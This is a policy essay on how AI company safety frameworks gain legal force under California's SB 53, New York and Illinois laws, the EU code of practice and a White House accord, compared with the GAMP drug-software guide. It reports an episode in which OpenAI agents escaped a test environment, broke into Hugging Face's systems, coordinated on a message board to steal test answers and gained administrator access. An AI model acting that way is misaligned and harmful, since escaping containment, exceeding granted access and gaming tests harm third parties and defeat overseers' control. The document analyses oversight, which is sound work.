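Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism of OpenAI's clause from the physicist Max Tegmark and others. One problem is that two companies can use each other as an excuse for not adding safeguards. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a major attack each year, and a second unprotected model would raise it to 1.1%. The second company can truthfully say that its model adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Once both models are released, the rival can say the same about its own. The risk stays near 1% if only one company adds safeguards,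 although it would almost disappear if both did.

OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival slows this process but does not stop it, because the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. These clauses also undo part of the benefit of a fixed starting point. A company can find that its model is dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 and still release it because it is not much more dangerous than what competitors already sell.

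### Rules written after the threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, the level above High. For cyberattacks, that threshold covers models that can break into many well-defended systems without human help. The framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

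In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a model called Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under tighter security. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

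OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards it thought such a model needed. It released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

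Good safeguards for Astra would have been hard to write in 2023, when nobody knew how such a model would behave. Google DeepMind likewise lets itself choose specific measures once a model reaches a threshold. But a company that waits until then has to decide how much safety is enough while it has an expensive product ready to sell.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum is a trade body through which developers share safety research and publish technical reports.

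One report by the Frontier Model Forum describes the safeguards its members use, such as removing dangerous material from training data, making a trained model forget it, or filtering dangerous answers. It also covers the known limitations of these methods, which helps anyone judging a company's claims. It leaves out organisational security, safety culture and how companies govern risk, so a developer could not learn from it who should have the power to stop a release.

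Early signs suggest that the Forum's reports could become a shared practice guide. Google DeepMind cites them as an influence on its framework, and OpenAI names the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use. But the report on safeguards mostly describes what members do, whereas GAMP sets out what a firm should do and what records it should keep. The frameworks also do not require developers to explain why they departed from a Forum report. GAMP gained much of its influence when FDA and other regulators began to recommend it, and a similar endorsement would probably increase the influence of the Forum's reports more than another edition would.

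AI companies borrow from one another's safety frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

### How the frameworks differ from GAMP

People from many drug companies, suppliers and consultancies write GAMP, and their interests partly conflict. A single company writes its own frontier safety framework, and it also builds the model, runs most of the tests and earns the revenue from a release. Anthropic's trustees provide some independence, but the board only has to consult them before it changes the company's safety policy.

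GAMP also gives drug makers and inspectors a common text. Two drug makers can compare how they validated a category 4 program, and an inspector can look up the same category. An official comparing AI companies would first have to work out whether OpenAI's "High" means the same as Google DeepMind's "critical capability level". The shared procedure helps, but two companies can follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions about the same model.

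AI companies' safety frameworks change much faster than GAMP 5, which ISPE left in place for 14 years. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes this quickly, and some of Anthropic's revisions strengthened outside review. But others weakened its promises, and no other company had to agree to them.

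Outsiders have little opportunity to object before an AI company changes its framework. ISPE, by contrast, sends drafts of its guides to reviewers in industry and government. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not see a change until it already applies. OpenAI takes advice from academics, other experts and the US government "where appropriate", so the company chooses whom to ask.

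The largest difference is that GAMP helps a drug maker meet a duty the law already imposes, whereas the AI frameworks also define which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has proposed yearly audits that would at first focus on whether a company followed its own stated process. Under such audits, a company could improve its result by promising less. Anthropic's policy recommends a stronger check, in which third parties decide whether each developer's argument for safety is good enough.

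Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary policies from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the "foundation" of its approach. Senior staff, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel, can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate document, so it can change its scaling policy without changing the text that the law requires it to follow.

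## How laws gave company frameworks legal force

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which makes large AI developers follow the safety frameworks they write. In its findings, the legislature called these frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. Legislators objected that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough, so they made the practice compulsory. According to the California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) rather than the companies.

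### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

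The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, but they must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers.

Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, since a more efficient company could build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The law therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the department can't change them itself.

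SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

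California's definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, which may be one reason OpenAI keeps a separate document for regulators.

### What the company still decides

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten subjects. The law lists the subjects, and the developer makes the choices in the right-hand column.

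| Subject the framework must describe | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry-consensus best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where to set them and how to test for them |
| Safeguards | Which ones to apply, and how strong they must be |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and how much risk may remain |
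| Assessment by third parties | Whom to invite, when, and what to show them |
| Updates to the framework | What prompts a change, apart from a yearly review |
| Security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Which attackers to defend against |
| Critical safety incidents | How to spot them and respond |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible for carrying out the framework |
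| Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Which tests and limits apply inside the company |

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define their risk thresholds but lets them choose where to set them. One developer could set its biological threshold at a model that can help a novice, and another at a model that can replace a team of experts, and both would meet the requirement by describing how they define their thresholds. The second could release a model with ordinary safeguards when the first would have to protect the same model more heavily. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require any developer to pause. It also does not clearly require outside testing, because a developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties.

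SB 53 is stricter about disclosure. Whenever a large developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

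The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It does this every three months unless it specifies "another reasonable schedule".

### The duty to keep to the framework

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document or file a required incident report, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a court may have to decide whether a company that skips the same test on four models has broken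 the law once or four times.

SB 53 lets the state enforce promises that companies made voluntarily. Suppose a company's framework commits it to a laboratory study before it releases any model that might help with biological weapons, but under pressure from a rival it releases such a model without the study. Before SB 53, the company would have faced criticism. Now the attorney general can take it to court. A competitor that never promised a study can release a similar model without one and break no rule.

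The company in this example could also weaken its framework first. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The public may therefore be reading an outdated version for up to 30 days, and after that the company is answerable only for the weaker one. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be, but the company must make it public, and the ban on misleading statements applies to it.

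Following the framework does not protect a company from other law, because SB 53 adds to existing legal duties and does not relieve anyone of them. Someone injured by a model could still sue for ordinary negligence and argue that the framework was too weak, just as the owner of the tugs could be liable even though other owners also had no radios. The legislature's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

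### What "industry-consensus best practices" does

SB 53 mentions best practices twice. Under the first of the ten subjects, a developer must describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A later clause encourages, but expressly does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

Neither clause names a document or defines consensus. Unlike the federal rules on adopting standards, SB 53 does not set requirements for a consensus body. A paper agreed on by four developers might qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are obvious candidates, as is anything the companies agree on about testing.

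Being mentioned in this way gives a private document very little force at first. A developer that ignored every Forum report would probably only have to say something about its reasons, or at least about its approach. But if a developer writes into its framework that it follows a particular report or standard, it has to comply, because SB 53 requires it to keep to its own framework. The same private text can therefore be legally binding on one company and optional for another.

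California created a firmer link for incident reporting, though only to government documents. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document satisfies California's reporting rules to the extent that it follows the document, and violates California law if it doesn't. California could therefore enforce federal guidance against a company that chose to follow it, even if the federal government could not.

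### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
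2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

On a plain reading, the first three items leave out most near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under this section. A model that broke into another company's computers would probably be reportable only if the damage was enormous, someone was hurt, or the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. Aviation regulators learn a good deal from flights that almost crashed, but California has so far given itself few ways to learn from near misses in AI.

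The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without naming companies, so the public will learn the number of incidents but possibly not whose models caused them.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

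### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York had already passed a bill, the RAISE Act, and in March 2026 it replaced the text with one that follows California's almost word for word in places. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as a set that looks intentionally coordinated.

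| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
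| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Private lawsuits for breaking the act | No express bar | Barred | Barred |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects as California's SB 53, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A general statement of principles would probably satisfy the California wording. The New York wording gives officials better grounds to send such a statement back, though much will depend on whether they do.

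New York has created an office to regulate large frontier developers. Each must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Each must also pay a share of the office's costs. Because payment is compulsory, a company can't threaten to withhold it after an unwelcome decision, which reduces the risk that industry funding leads to capture. A developer also needs the office's agreement to use an alternative schedule for summaries of internal risk, whereas in California it can set that schedule itself.

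New York's deadline for incident reports also differs. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay its report until an internal inquiry reaches a formal conclusion. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the same 72-hour limit for Illinois, with 24 hours where there is an imminent risk to life.

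Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which large developers must arrange from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements and gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The public has no legal right to see the redacted material in any of the three states. The act also has rules on keeping and publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from 2027, and the framework and audit rules from 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

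The framework's design limits what an audit can find. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor could find that a company skipped a promised test, but would seemingly have nothing to report if the company had set its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

The NYU centre says New York legislators quietly removed an audit requirement after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. This is the kind of shift toward industry that Carpenter and Moss look for, though their test also requires evidence of what the companies intended and how much the public lost. Illinois passed an audit requirement within months, despite opposition from most of the technology lobby, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The public may therefore have lost little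 in the case of companies that operate in both states.

This approach has supporters with different political views. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington foreign policy institute, reports signs of an emerging consensus on regulating through published frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. New York's office could still add detail through guidance.

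### "Trust but verify"

The three state laws share a rationale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) first set it out under the name "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the most thorough account of how to carry it out.

Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence while the debate continues. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work. Ziosi and colleagues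 regard SB 53 as a first step that will, and should, be followed by others.

SB 53 does much more to set out what companies must report than to check whether their reports are true. The act doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to test a model, inspect a company or demand the raw results behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate, and whistleblowers can disclose what a company left out, but both usually need a reason to look. A meat inspector, by contrast, can routinely read a plant's records and take samples. Illinois's auditors will fill some of this gap from 2028, and California will benefit if they audit the same companies.

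Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices California still has to make. One is which companies the law should cover, which the Department of Technology will have to address in its first recommendations. Another is how detailed a framework has to be. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant" document, but doesn't specify how much a framework must reveal about, for instance, the test scores that would trigger stronger safeguards. If the attorney general accepts brief frameworks in the first few years, companies and their lawyers will come to treat them as what the law requires. Edelman found that employment law came to reflect employers' procedures in a similar way.

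The Office of Emergency Services must also review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public, so it needs a way to tell urgent warnings from minor complaints. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to increase its supply of evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

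Three people who worked on the Carnegie report moved to the state government or AI companies after finishing their work on it. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write both the Carnegie report and the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. Kwak's research on shared outlooks is a reason to watch such moves, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to choose the stronger verification that the Carnegie report calls for.

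### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act itself requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the American laws set their threshold at ten times that figure.

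These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Act has let the Commission fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The Act doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk, but a code of practice does. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the drafting. Around a thousand participants, including AI companies, researchers, authors' groups and civil society organisations, commented on successive drafts. The companies also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

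The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to write a safety framework, much as SB 53 does, but specifies more of the contents. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the code appeared, so a signatory may have to assess a risk under the code that its voluntary policy leaves out.

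A signatory then defines measurable tiers of risk, explains why it considers a given level acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It must use independent evaluators as well as its own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company still proposes how much risk is acceptable, but unlike in California, it has to justify that level to an authority that can ask for more.

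More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. The Commission and the member states judged the code adequate, and the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to it. The Commission may also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act, and can expect more questions. Meta, which didn't sign, is in much the same position as a drug maker that validates its software without GAMP. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing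 doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### European standards that are running late

A full presumption will have to come from harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, assigned this work to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. Its voting members are national standards bodies, which send experts to take part. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare a specialist for several years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in early 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer groups also take part, but with far fewer people.

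The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, by April 2025. The committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including the option of publishing a standard without the usual final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission approves it.

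JTC 21's standards mainly support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, largely because the standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. When a law relies on a committee for its details, delays in the committee's work can also delay the law's protection of the public.

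Under the Act, providers can rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The first standards do not cover the most capable general-purpose models, so the code will probably remain the main guide for frontier developers for some time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-sided promise called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Sundar Pichai for Google. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

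1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
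4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that skipped its audit would not be fined, and nobody could take it to court for breaking the accord. Officials could embarrass the company or ask Congress for a law, although Trump has so far opposed federal legislation.

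The original text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force agreed on some deadlines with the companies in early December. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

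On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own standards, so six auditors could approve six different levels of protection.

Professional auditors have criticised the lack of rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that would gain from formal requirements, and Desai's sells this kind of assessment. They still have a point, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute is more favourable. In *The Joint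 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he sees a path toward a standard for self-regulation but accepts that the accord leaves other questions unanswered.

State law could give the accord some of the force it lacks. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a signatory announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, California's attorney general might have a case. The four layers could also come to count as an industry-consensus best practice, which large developers would then have to address in their frameworks.

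### Where each instrument stands

In order of increasing reliance, a government can ignore a private document, cite it, train inspectors on it, presume that firms following it comply with the law, incorporate it into law, or order each firm to write its own.

| Document | Degree of reliance | What happens to a company that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks under the three state laws | Sixth: the state orders each firm to write one and keep to it | A civil penalty, unless it changes the framework first |
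| Best practices mentioned in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Below the second: the laws name no document | Nothing, unless its own framework adopts them |
| EU code of practice | Between the second and fourth: the Commission endorses it but does not presume compliance | It must prove compliance in another way |
| JTC 21's standards | Fourth, once the Commission has published the references | It loses the presumption and must prove compliance in another way |
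| Controls written under the Joint Commitment | Second: the government endorses them | Bad publicity |

This scale measures legal force, which is a poor guide to how much an instrument requires of companies. The state laws rank highest, yet a Californian developer can meet its main duty by setting itself an easy threshold and keeping to it. No company has to sign the European code, but a signatory must assess four named risks and justify the level of risk it accepts. If its framework proves inadequate, the signatory still has a duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risk, just as a drug maker must still validate its software when a guide is inadequate. SB 53 has no such underlying duty, so an official who thinks a company's threshold is too high has little in the act to enforce.

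## Which risks carry over to AI company frameworks

GAMP is a favorable precedent for AI companies. Drug regulators have pointed firms to this industry-written guide for more than 20 years, and nobody has traced a drug disaster to it. Like drug firms, AI companies know their products better than officials do and have written down how to check them, so a defender of their frameworks can argue that governments should rely on those too.

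The argument rests on an unproven premise, because nobody has shown that GAMP made medicines safer. Even if it did, the improvement might be due to the system around it. Drug makers have an underlying duty to meet, inspectors who know what to look for, many competitors, and software that fails in familiar ways, while the AI industry has only some of these.

### Where the comparison with GAMP breaks down

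A drug maker must validate its software properly even if GAMP's guidance is inadequate. Europe's AI Act imposes a similar duty on AI companies, but SB 53 does not. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that, under SB 53, a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released and have no duty to reduce it.

Drug inspectors can also walk into a factory and read the raw data. Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection. Officials have no comparable power over an AI developer. In late September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about its models' attack on Hugging Face (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, and his *Complaint for Abatement,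 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of responding with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has engaged "constructively" with his office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The number of firms matters because inspectors learn by comparison. Someone who has visited fifty laboratories can tell if the fifty-first is unusually careless. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each has its own framework, so an official has little to compare any one framework with. But a government could afford to station a specialist in each of six AI companies, which it couldn't do for every drug factory.

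Most failures in drug software are familiar, such as programs rounding numbers incorrectly, analysts sharing passwords, or someone deleting a bad result. A laboratory can write a test for each. The attack on Hugging Face was stranger. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) found a message board, and 700 joined the attack. They were essentially trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them.

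Few people would have written a test script for that. But Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He has a point, since nobody had to predict the message board to know that a sealed test environment shouldn't have a way out to the internet. Some of AI's failures are new, but companies could have tested for the ones that are old security problems.

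### The five conditions

The record of other industries suggested five conditions under which private rules might work. Frontier AI meets them unevenly.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulator able to step in | Yes in the EU; in California, only if a company breaks its framework or misleads the public, not if the framework is weak |
| Outside checking | Mostly by reviewers whom the companies invite; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
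| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of turnover in the EU |
| Harm shared when one firm fails | Strong for reputation, but no company has to pay for another's accident |
| Measurable outcomes | Companies count their own incidents; catastrophes are too rare to measure |

AI companies do suffer for one another's failures. In November four advocacy groups sued five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face, but it names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants alongside OpenAI. It also lists incidents involving other companies' models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

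Nuclear operators responded to shared blame by sending experts into one another's plants. AI companies have no such arrangement, and a company can also excuse its own failure by pointing out that others share it. For example, OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California's lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

In the other industries, private rules worked best where following them also helped the firm. Keeping AI agents contained helps the firm too. The California complaint describes OpenAI's own agents gaining administrator-level access to critical company systems, and OpenAI has selfish reasons to prevent a repeat. It would gain much less from stopping a stranger from making a pathogen. If the pattern holds for AI, frameworks deserve more trust on security than on biological weapons.

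### Companies may promise less when promises are enforceable

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to be careful about what it promises there. Suppose a developer considers promising to run a laboratory study before releasing any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If it breaks that promise, it risks a $1 million fine. With a 20% chance that the attorney general finds out and wins, the expected fine is $200,000. If the developer promises only to "consider appropriate studies", it can skip the study without risking the fine, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vague version.

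The fine gives developers a slight reason to promise less, but it is too small to make them keep a precise promise. If the study would cost $5 million in delayed sales, the developer saves an average of $4.8 million by breaking its promise. At the same odds of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 million to change that. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $17 billion in revenue that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

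An early dispute over SB 53 was about this kind of wording. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

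OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, didn't find the same documents ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

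OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant. But it settled the meaning as it released the product the rule was supposed to govern, and other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed that the ambiguity helped its defence.

It is harder to show that the law has already made companies promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, and it keeps its Californian commitments in a separate document. OpenAI also published a separate framework for regulators, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing is consistent with the law having this effect, but OpenAI had already narrowed its voluntary framework in 2025, before any state could enforce it.

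Defenders of SB 53 can reply that companies have better reasons than a fine to make real promises. The law makes their frameworks public, so journalists, customers and potential recruits can compare them, and a company with an empty framework would be embarrassed.

Before the law existed, the risk of embarrassment had a mixed record of getting companies to keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises that the industry first made in 2023. The average was 52%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they showed. Customers comparing the companies would also have had to rely on those disclosures.

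Lawsuits are a stronger reply. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its caption does not cite SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 for every violation of the unfair competition law. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

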